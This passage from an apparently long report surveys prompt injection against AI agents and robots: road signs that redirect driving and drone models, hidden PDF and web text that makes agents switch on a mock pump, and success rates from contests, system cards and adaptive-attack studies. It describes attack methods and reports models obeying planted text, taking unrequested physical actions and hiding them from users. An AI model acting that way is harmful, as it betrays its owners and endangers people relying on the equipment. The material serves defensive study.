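| Robotic car, sign on obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

With no sign present, InternVL, a small open model, still made the attacker's choice in a third of the driving scenes, so it would be an unsafe driver even without an attacker. Adding the sign had only a modest effect on it. GPT-4o drove better but was easier to redirect. The researchers suggest this may be because it reads text better.

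(The university's announcement, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), gives 95.5% for the police car and 68.1% for landing. The paper's tables show about 92% and 73% on the images used to design the signs.)

Burbano and colleagues also let the model steer a simulated drone through a whole landing, rather than judge a single photograph. Without a sign, the drone landed on the clear roof every time. With a sign on the other roof, which was covered in debris, it landed there in 92% of runs, even though the height, angle and light kept changing.

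In its explanations during the robotic car test, GPT-4o identified an obstacle and said that driving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that going forward was safe. Shah found something similar with log entries, where a model could identify a danger and act anyway.

### Tests on other robots in 2026

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tried simpler signs in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They placed printed notes next to plastic fruit and coloured baskets, photographed the table from above, and asked three models which item a robot arm should pick up and where to put it. Over 1,800 attempts per model, GPT-4o chose what the note's author wanted 27.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0%. A friendly note with no instruction never had that effect.

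Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked either. Notes that posed as an operator's order or a safety rule worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57 to 80% of attempts, depending on how the task was worded. Giving the robot a fuller description of its task didn't help. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule failed every time when the operator hadn't spelled out the rule, but worked in 38% of attempts on Gemini when the operator had.

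GPT-4o's 27% is far below its results in CHAI, but both come from the same model on different tasks, so the gap doesn't show progress. Samarakoon and colleagues wrote their notes by hand and didn't tune them to the target.

One defence, software that covered all text in the image before the model saw it, stopped every attack, much as neutral labels did for logs in AIOpsShield. But it would also stop a robot from reading labels to find the right medicine on a shelf. Telling the model to disregard text in the scene kept that ability in principle and cut the share of notes Gemini followed to 0.3%, but GPT-4o still followed 6.7%.

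A robot that ignores too much text can also cause harm. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), GPT-4o controlled a real robotic arm and was asked to put a toy in a box. It ignored a handwritten warning that the toy's paint was still wet. In a second trial, it refused a legitimate request because of words in a nearby artwork.

Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into movements without writing out a plan. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models, mostly in simulation, with visual cues such as written text, arrows and signs. When a cue conflicted with the instruction, the models completed the instructed task in 84 to 95% of runs and never completed the cue's task. When there was no instruction, they completed the cue's task in 32 to 60% of runs.

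Qian and colleagues warn that the zero, though encouraging, may simply mean the models are bad at following cues. That can't be the full explanation, because six of the seven models completed between 34 and 61% of the cued tasks when told to follow the cue. The results without an instruction are harder to interpret. OpenVLA-OFT never completed the cued task when told to follow the cue, but completed it in 60% of runs with no instruction. It may have been repeating a task it had been trained on in a similar scene. Runs with neither an instruction nor a cue would help show whether it was doing that or following the cue.

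So the effect persists in robots that plan with a general-purpose model, but a clear instruction protected the newer control models in this test. That protection could disappear if an owner combines the two kinds of model, because a planner misled by a sign would pass on the attacker's instruction as an ordinary one, which the control model is built to follow.

### What moved, and which limits remain

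Nobody was injured in any of these studies. The Gemini attacks physically opened windows and switched on a boiler and lights, but the researchers only inferred the burglary. CHAI's drones flew only in simulators. Its percentages for the robotic car are based on the commands the model gave in response to photographs from the car's camera, not on collisions, and no people were present. Samarakoon and colleagues used still images, so their robot arm didn't move. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) found that planted text could induce harmful actions in simulated kitchen robots. One of the attacker's goals was to shut a knife inside a microwave, but the simulator doesn't model fire or injury.

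Whether a bad command hurts someone depends partly on equipment that works independently of the model. Burbano and colleagues describe no separate collision avoidance on their robotic car. If a distance sensor controlled the brakes directly, the car would stop short of the obstacle even if the model had ordered it forward. A speed limit in the motor controller wouldn't prevent the wrong turn, but halving the car's speed would cut its kinetic energy to a quarter and shorten its stopping distance. Industrial plants have dedicated safety systems for the same purpose.

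These limits only stop movements that are dangerous in themselves. A drone that follows the wrong car while the police car goes the other way is still flying safely, so a speed limit won't correct the mistake. On the crowded roof, an obstacle sensor might stop the drone from landing on people, but the drone would still need a place to land.

A window has the same problem, because opening is a normal function. A motor can stop if a hand is in the way, but it can't detect that the resident is out. Requiring the resident's confirmation is a useful limit, but its safety depends on which part of the system asks. If Gemini asks in the conversation and also interprets the answer, an attacker can try to make the resident's "yes" trigger the attacker's action, as Rehberger did. A button on the phone or on the window itself is safer if it names the action and the window won't move until someone presses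 it. The planted text can still cause the request to appear, but a resident who has just thanked Gemini for a list of meetings will probably wonder why she is being asked to open a window.

Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, and a way to reverse an action afterwards. Both depend on someone noticing. They work reasonably well for lights, but if a resident closes her window remotely an hour after it opened, an intruder may already have entered.

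## Assistants with write access to industrial equipment

Just as a home assistant can open a window, an assistant connected to a plant's control system can operate equipment that a whole town may depend on. In 2025 a security researcher who writes as veganmosfet twice used planted text to make an AI agent switch on a pump. The text was in an emailed PDF in July and on a web page in November. Both times the control system was a mock-up the researcher had built, so no real pump was switched on.

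### Reading a value and writing one

A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer wired to sensors and motors, runs each pump at the hypothetical water utility. Many times a second, the controller reads its sensors, runs its program using the settings staff have entered, and sends new commands to the motors. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software connects these controllers to a control room, where an operator can watch the pressure at pump 3, see alarms and enter a new pressure setting.

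The software stores each of these items as a named value, which engineers call a tag or datapoint. One tag might hold the pump's measured flow and another the command that makes it run. Reading a tag returns its value and does not affect the pump. Writing replaces the value, and if the controller uses that tag, the pump may start, stop or speed up. The two tool calls look much alike, since a read gives the tag's name and a write gives the name and a new value.

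Read access also carries some risk, because an assistant can leak the plant data it reads. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists network diagrams, equipment inventories and logic diagrams among the data most useful to an attacker. An attacker who obtains them still needs write access to affect the equipment.

According to the same document, companies typically use language models on their business networks, possibly with data exported from the plant. In both of veganmosfet's demonstrations, the model could write to the control system directly.

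### A pump command in a salary request

For the July demonstration, the researcher installed an open-source MCP server, a program that let an AI application read and write tags in WinCC, a Siemens SCADA product. The researcher then wrote a simple imitation of WinCC for the application to control.

*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, by veganmosfet, describes an engineer who uses the Claude desktop application both for the control system and for everyday work such as summarising email. Anyone who knows the engineer's address can send a PDF. The PDF in this case looked like a request for a salary review but contained text invisible to a human reader. When the user asked for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a normal one and also called the tool that writes tags, which switched on the simulated pump.

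The application could ask for approval before such a call, but the engineer had tired of the requests and earlier clicked "always accept". This approved every later write, including one prompted by instructions in a stranger's PDF. Engineers who change settings all day have a good reason to click it, so the approval step is most likely to be missing where people use the write tool most.

In the fictional part of the story, meant to show what could follow, the pump starts during a production phase when it should be off, and several machines are damaged. The test showed only that the model made the call and the mock-up accepted it.

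The researcher found no bug in the MCP server, which worked as intended. The attack also needed less than Willison's lethal trifecta. It required a way to get text to the model and a tool that can take actions, but no way to send data out, because the attacker didn't want any data. Blocking outside images and links, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak, would therefore not have helped.

### Six models and a web page

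In November the researcher built a small agent that could fetch web pages and read files, and connected it to a new mock-up with four tags: whether the pump was running, its flow, a tank level and an alarm. The agent had instructions to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else. The write tool's description included a warning that the tool controlled real industrial equipment.

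The user asked the agent to fetch or summarise a web page containing invisible text meant to make it switch on the pump. *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, by veganmosfet, reports that the attack worked on all six models tested. The same text worked on the four open models, which ranged from 4 billion to 230 billion parameters, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a different one. GPT-5 took the most effort because it refused to operate the pump without explicit permission until the researcher found wording that overcame this.

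These results show that each model could fail, but not how often. The researcher adjusted the text for each model and didn't report how many versions failed before one worked, or how often the final version worked when repeated. The researcher expects that someone with more time could write a text that works reliably even on GPT-5. That may be true, but the experiment didn't test it.

The agent also had no permission checks, so it executed every write the model requested. The experiment can't show whether a confirmation step would have stopped the attack, but it shows that a warning in a tool's description is a weak safeguard, because the warning is only more text in the context.

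The planted text named the pump's tag, which an outsider wouldn't normally know. This may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the agent had a tool that listed every tag in the system. The models could also correct small mistakes. The text for GPT-4o gave the new value in the wrong form, and the model worked out the correct form.

Afterwards the researcher complained to the models that they had broken the factory. GPT-5 apologised, promised not to write again without permission, and suggested making the assistant read-only by default. The promise offers little protection because it exists only in that conversation. Read-only access is a sound suggestion, and veganmosfet similarly recommends removing the write tools from the MCP server and turning off writes in the SCADA software itself. The SCADA setting still blocks writes if the agent finds another way to connect. A working plant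 would presumably apply it only to the agent's account, because operators still need to change settings.

### From an accepted write to a physical effect

The mock-ups had no controller and no water in the pipes, and they stored whatever value they received. In a real plant, either the controller or the water can undo a write.

Planted text could make the utility's agent write "on" to the run command for pump 3. The controller recalculates that command every cycle, so if its program has the pump off, it may overwrite the agent's value within a fraction of a second. A write to the pressure setting is more likely to last, because the program reads the setting without changing it and runs the pump to reach that pressure. The agent could also write to a tag that the controller doesn't use.

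*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a write leads to a lasting effect. It gave AI agents network access to four commercial controllers, each running a simulated process such as a heated tank, and told the agents to push the process into a harmful state. The agents were working for the attacker from the start rather than being hijacked by prompt injection, but once a controller accepts a write, the effect doesn't depend on why the agent sent it.

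In 137 of 240 runs, the agent changed a value that the process depended on. In 75 of those, the process then stayed in the harmful state for at least 30 seconds. In another 40, the process stayed in a milder warning state for at least five seconds, but the agent couldn't complete or hold the full harmful state. In the remaining 22, the process didn't stay in even the warning state for five seconds.

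Counting accepted writes would therefore have greatly overstated the physical harm, though by how much depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 97. The weaker models' lack of skill provided much of the simulated plants' protection, and plant owners can't rely on that for long.

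The agents in this study had up to 100 actions and could see how the process responded. In a matched set of runs, more detailed readings raised the share of relevant writes that led to lasting harm from 44% to 64%. An attacker who puts text in a PDF usually gets no readings, but the plant's own agent can read them, so in principle it could check the effect of a write and try again on the attacker's behalf. Neither of veganmosfet's demonstrations tested whether an agent would do this.

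### Interlocks and independent safety systems

Engineers build in protections against bad commands because operators make mistakes and sensors fail. An interlock is a rule that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, it can prevent a pump from starting while its inlet valve is closed. A trip shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a limit. In veganmosfet's story, an interlock that let the pump run only in the right phase of production would have blocked the command, whoever sent it.

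An independent safety system has its own sensors, logic and way of stopping the equipment. At pump 3, this could be as simple as a pressure switch on the pipe that cuts power to the motor. The agent could write any pressure setting into the SCADA software, and the switch would still open at the same pressure, because the agent cannot write to the switch.

An interlock inside the ordinary controller gives less protection if the controller stores the interlock's limit in a tag, because an agent that can write to that tag can raise the limit and then exceed the old one. Where the consequences justify it, Zhou and colleagues advise that safety mechanisms shouldn't rely on values exposed through the same writable interface.

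Even a limit that nobody can change may be set at the wrong level. In the study's heating process, the harmful state began above 130°C, but the trip was meant to prevent more extreme temperatures and acted only above 135°C. Agents held the temperature above 130°C for 30 seconds in 20 of the 36 runs in which they had changed a relevant value.

Limits on single measurements can also miss a dangerous combination. In another process, harm occurred when a tank was both very full and hot. When the level got too high, the recovery program adjusted the inlet and the drain but not the heater, and agents kept the tank in the harmful state in 19 of 34 runs. The control programs were made for the benchmark, so these figures don't show how common such gaps are in real plants, but an engineer can check for them before connecting an agent.

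A safety system that works perfectly can still leave people without a service. If the pressure switch stops pump 3, the pipe survives but the houses uphill may lose their water. An attacker who wants an outage doesn't need to defeat the safety system and may just trigger it repeatedly. A planted request to switch a pump off can also cause an outage, and few interlocks would block it because it is a normal command.

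Attackers sometimes target safety equipment. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued with four other US agencies, includes safety controllers among the targeted models and warns that intruders could tamper with interlocks and emergency shutdown systems. If an assistant were connected to those controllers, an attacker could use planted text to reach the equipment meant to limit the damage.

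### The December 2025 principles

On December 3, 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies ask operators to understand AI, consider whether a plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. The advice is voluntary.

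CISA and its partners name prompt injection as a risk specific to AI, but refer readers to general advice on secure development, integration and testing. They are more worried about reliability. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant, because the models can make up plausible but false information. Several of the measures they recommend would still limit what planted text can do.

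The most useful of these is network separation. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data to the AI system without giving that system a lasting connection back. Where data has to cross into the business network, they recommend one-way transfer. At the water utility, the SCADA software would send a copy of its readings to an office database, and the agent would read the copy. The contractor's ticket could still make the agent write a false summary, but the agent would have no route to the pump. By contrast, the engineer in veganmosfet's July story had one application that both read strangers' email and held a connection into the control system.

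As with removing the write tool, the utility would have to give up the routine pressure adjustments it wanted from the agent.

For operators who want AI to control equipment, the principles require people to stay involved. The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", an engineering term for protection against physical harm. They advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI only makes recommendations, operators can review them through their existing process for approving changes.

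An engineer may still approve a pressure change because she trusts a summary that the contractor's ticket has corrupted. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor or their own senses. An engineer who inspects pump 3 in person would probably notice that its pressure is normal.

False information can also enter through paperwork. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) examines language models that read existing industrial documents to produce new ones, such as compliance records. Text planted in the source documents could make the model falsify a figure or omit a requirement, and later technical work might rely on the result. The paper found no earlier research that directly addressed such attacks. A one-way connection wouldn't stop such an attack, because the error would reach the plant through a person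 who trusts the document.

The agencies also want fail-safe mechanisms that return a process to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI system fails. Operators should decide in advance how to bypass the AI, include its failures in their safety and emergency procedures, and maintain the skills to run the plant without it. They should also set thresholds for switching back, such as a minimum performance or safety standard for the AI's output.

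Such a threshold works well when a model stops responding or produces nonsense, but a successful injection may not trigger it, because the agent can send a correctly formed command with a value inside the normal range. The fallback is still useful once someone has noticed the attack. To help people notice, CISA and its partners recommend that logs record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of staff and other machines. An investigator could at least see that the agent, not an engineer, changed the pressure.

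More detailed guidance may follow. In September 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) for public comment until November 30. The changes listed in the announcement include more on water systems, network monitoring and the protection of system management functions, but nothing on AI.

### Intruders who use AI themselves

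A brief search of news reports and the web in early December 2026 found no confirmed case of planted text making an AI agent operate equipment at a working plant. A plant might not publish such an incident or even recognise it. But it's also likely that few plants have given a language model write access, since companies mostly use these models on business networks.

In many reported "AI attacks" on industrial systems, an intruder uses an AI model as a tool rather than targeting one with prompt injection. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes how an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the control systems, recognised its importance without being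 told, and ran an automated attempt to guess its password. The attempt failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the intruder had reached the control network.

The intruders in the NSA's August 2026 warning also have AI models write scripts that can read and change the memory of Siemens controllers exposed to the internet. They disguise the scripts as monitoring tools. The NSA and its partners think the intruders are using read access to study their targets and prepare to write to them later.

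Laboratory tests suggest that these attackers will become more capable. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios at a lab run by the consulting firm Booz Allen, and moved physical equipment. In one case, they went from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

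In all these cases, the intruder runs the AI and has to find a way into the network, whether or not the target uses AI. Prompt injection works only if the plant has its own agent that reads outside text and can write to the equipment.

Strong passwords, software updates and keeping controllers off the internet make an intruder's work harder, but they don't stop an agent that has a valid login. Removing the agent's write tool blocks the injected command but not an intruder who uses a script. A connection that only carries data out of the plant helps against both. At the Mexican utility, the intruder failed to guess the password to the linking server. If the utility had given an assistant that password, the intruder could have tried to get a planted message to the assistant instead.

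## How often agents obey planted text

Published estimates of how often agents obey planted text range from well under 1% to more than 90%. In LogJack, the same log entries produced rates from 0 to 86%, depending on the model. Some of this spread reflects real differences between models, but a good deal of it comes from who wrote the planted text, how many tries they had and what the researchers counted as obeying.

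### The public contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, pays members of the public to attack AI agents on its website. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early contest that covered indirect prompt injection among other attacks. In the paper's example, the attacker is the user, who persuades a medical assistant over several messages to disclose another patient's records.

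The next contest, in late 2025, covered only indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several of the companies whose models were attacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They attacked 13 models from nine companies. The website hid the models' names, which made it hard to single out one company's product.

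In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check her inbox for urgent messages. The participant controls the text of a marketing email in that inbox. The participant succeeds if the text makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline. Other scenarios involve coding agents and agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

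Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a second judge then scored the agent's reply to the user, and the attack failed if the reply revealed it. Dziemian and colleagues defined an attempt as one planted text tried on one model in one scenario. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

Every model failed some of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts on it, and at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attackers succeeding in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

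Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools directly, at an overall rate of 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. That order didn't hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% in computer use, nearly double its rate with tools.

Within Anthropic's family, more capable models were harder to fool. Attacks succeeded at rates of 1.3% against the small Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Across all 13 models, however, resistance was only weakly linked to scores on a difficult science test, and the link could have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on that test, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think the way a company trains its models matters more than raw capability, but with only 13 models, their analysis could easily have missed a moderate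 link between capability and resistance.

### What the percentages count

The concealment rule lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the attack stayed hidden from the user in only about half of those. For Opus 4.5, 24% stayed hidden, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. The higher figure is the relevant one for an agent that can change the pressure at pump 3, because the pressure changes whether or not the agent mentions it. An engineer who reads about the change can at least reverse it.

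Participants also saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause, advantages that most attackers lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

The 8.5% success rate averages over all attempts, including those by beginners and early drafts by people who later found something that worked. Participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those submissions succeeded. An attacker who already has a proven text can expect to do much better than the average contestant.

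To compare how well the models resisted attack, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed 45% of them and Opus 4.5 obeyed 2.5%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the contest, obeyed 16%.

An attack's success rate depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. If a company tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones, a good result is therefore little evidence that the model is secure.

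Some attacks could also be reused against new targets with hardly any changes. One participant wrote 63 successful attacks that differed by only a few words, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Google DeepMind produced a third figure for the same generation of Gemini by testing it in an email scenario with an automated attacker, which discards texts that fail and develops those that look promising. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 therefore obeyed about 9% of contestants' attempts, about 45% of attacks already known to work on some model, and about 54% of attacks from a program that could keep revising. All three are fair measurements, but an owner who saw only the first would badly underestimate a determined attacker.

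### Figures from the model makers

AI companies usually publish a system card, a document of test results, with each new model. Anthropic's cards use a benchmark that Gray Swan builds from its contests. Gray Swan has held five more contests since the first, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The version of the benchmark in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

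| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Almost all of Fable 5.1's failures came when operating a computer through its graphical interface. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 4.1% there, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero with ordinary tools.

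The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53%. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference, but the test conditions weren't equal. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the extra protections against prompt injection that Anthropic adds to its products. It tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include such protections. In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, a filter meant to prevent misuse in cybersecurity or biology redirected the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This seems not to have affected the result, since the older model failed once in 1,653 runs and Fable 5.1 failed four times in 5,471.

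The same model can also get a different score when the benchmark changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The September card lists Opus 5 at 4.8%, but Anthropic had by then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and begun to include the answers of fallback models, so the increase is not evidence that Opus 5 got worse. Comparing figures from one card to the next therefore requires checking the list of attacks.

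Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly. Contestants tailor their texts to the model they are attacking, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models the contestants had not attacked. Excluding them makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the table shows how new models handle attacks designed for other models.

OpenAI tests its models with attacks from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rate was 3.77% when an attack arrived through a tool, as it would for an agent reading email or tickets. In October, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% for resisting indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection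 Defense*), which corresponds to an attack success rate of 2.87%.

The scores don't show that GPT-6 Sol is nearly thirty times as easy to fool as Fable 5.1, because GPT-Red and Gray Swan's contestants wrote different texts for different tasks. A company that builds a stronger attacker will also publish a worse score for the same model.

Even the ranking of models can change from one test to another. Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 versions, obeyed planted text least often in OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, at a rate of 2.94%. Yet when Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks from GitHub on five recent models, Luna was the only one that complied with any.

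Evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, an outside security company. It describes its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. This claim is partly advertising. If it is accurate, Gemini 4 Carbon had resisted attacks in every other benchmark PromptArmor knew of but was not immune to them.

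Companies replace models faster than outsiders can test them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the figures for Fable 5.1 already describe an older version.

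### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops known attacks can still fail against one designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had typically used fixed collections of known attacks or weak automated attackers that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapted to each defence, and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

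The original results may have been correct, since the defences did stop the attacks in the collections, but a real attacker who fails can try something else. A useful evaluation therefore has to give the attacker knowledge of the defence and time to revise. Anthropic also warns in its card that fixed datasets can provide "a false sense of security", and it runs separate tests with attackers that learn from the model's responses.

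Since August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has by default used an automatic safety check in place of most requests for the user's approval. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test this mode, and the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No injection succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an attack by Johann Rehberger, who had earlier found the delayed attack on Gemini, worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

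If 720 independent runs produce no successes, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.4%. But that calculation covers only attacks drawn from the same source as the 72 scenarios, and Rehberger's wasn't. His web page gave the agent an ordinary task with obstacles, without asking for anything harmful, and the agent's own workaround ended up running the attacker's code. As Rehberger puts it, "An attack does not tell the model what to do." AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses worked similarly, and a test made up of planted commands would miss both attacks.

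A model that resists planted text in one kind of work may not resist it in another. Claude Opus 4.5 was tested in late 2025 against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. In a comparison of the Anthropic and OpenAI system cards, VentureBeat reports that Shade often succeeded when the model was coding but never when it was operating a computer with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the pattern reversed. A later VentureBeat article gives attack success rates of zero in a constrained coding environment and 17.8% on a single attempt with a graphical interface. Anthropic may have changed the tests between the two cards, so the model itself may not have changed as much as the results did. Either way, a company choosing Opus 4.6 for computer use could not have relied on Opus 4.5's score of zero.

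Most of this testing uses simulated mailboxes and websites. Gray Swan has since opened a three-week bug bounty, sponsored by several AI companies, in which people attack agent software in actual use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the most realistic challenge of its kind so far, though Beam's developer is one of the sponsors.

### Two hundred poisoned documents

A low rate per attempt can still give an attacker good odds, because planted text is cheap to repeat. Suppose an agent obeys 1% of planted texts and an attacker gets such texts into 200 documents that the agent will read. The agent has a 99% chance of resisting any one of them. If the attempts are independent, its chance of resisting all 200 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. The attacker's chance of at least one success is therefore

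1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

He would have a 50% chance after 69 documents. Cutting the rate to 0.1% per document would lower his chance over 200 documents to 18%, which is a large improvement but still far too high for an agent that can burst a water main.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If the attacker puts the same sentence in all 200 documents and the model reliably detects that sentence, the 200th copy is no more likely to work than the first. In the extreme case, 1% of possible texts always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one text and copies it 200 times then has a 1% chance of success, not 87%.

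Shade's attacks on Opus 4.5 in coding had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, according to VentureBeat. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the success rate much more at a hundred attempts than at ten.

One simple explanation is that some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Suppose that no attack ever worked in 37% of tasks, and that each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The overall success rate would then be 4.7% for a single attempt, 34% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, when attacks would have succeeded on nearly every vulnerable task. These rates match the reported figures almost exactly. Three figures aren't enough to prove that the tasks divided so neatly, but they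 do rule out a single fixed chance of success for every attempt.

Opus 4.6 shows the same flattening with a graphical interface. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 78.6% over 200 attempts, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. The formula therefore overstated the attacker's chance, but 57% is still a high risk for the system's owner.

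Attempts can also affect each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who sees why one text failed can write a better one, so his tenth attempt has a higher chance of success than his first. In Gray Swan's contest, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For several models the success rate jumped partway through, perhaps because somebody had found an effective method and reused it. But each failed attempt also gives the operator a chance to notice the attack, and an operator who spots three strange tickets from one contractor can block the other 197.

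Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent has a 1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect ten successes on average, whether or not the agents' responses are independent. But the number of successes varies more from one attack to the next when the agents tend to respond alike. Agents that run on different models with different instructions might produce around ten successes each time, while a thousand copies of the same assistant will more often produce none and occasionally produce hundreds.

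The owner has little control over how many strangers write to the agent. Even a very resistant model will eventually obey planted text if it reads enough of it, which is the main argument for designs such as CaMeL that don't depend on the model's resistance.

### Planted text on the open web

Contests and benchmarks measure what an agent does after reading planted text, while web scans measure how much of that text is online. Google and the security company Forcepoint reported on such scans in April 2026, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described cases it observed. In July 2026 another security company, Zscaler, reported on web pages designed to get cryptocurrency payments from AI agents.

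A page of this kind is evidence that someone hoped an agent with access to money would visit. To establish that an agent obeyed, an investigator needs further evidence, such as the agent's log of tool calls or an owner's report of a payment she never intended. The number of planted attacks can be far larger than the number that succeed. For example, nearly all the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub failed when replayed on recent models.

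There are probably more victims than those known, though nobody can say how many more. Thousands of attacks in Gray Swan's contest succeeded while leaving the user with an ordinary-looking answer, and a real user who received such an answer would have no reason to report an attack. Cryptocurrency payments are a partial exception because most blockchains are public. Anyone can look up whether the address on a malicious page has received money, but not whether the sender was a person or an agent.

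Keeping such a page online costs an attacker almost nothing, and each agent that visits is another attempt. A low success rate is enough if some of those agents can make payments.

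## CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

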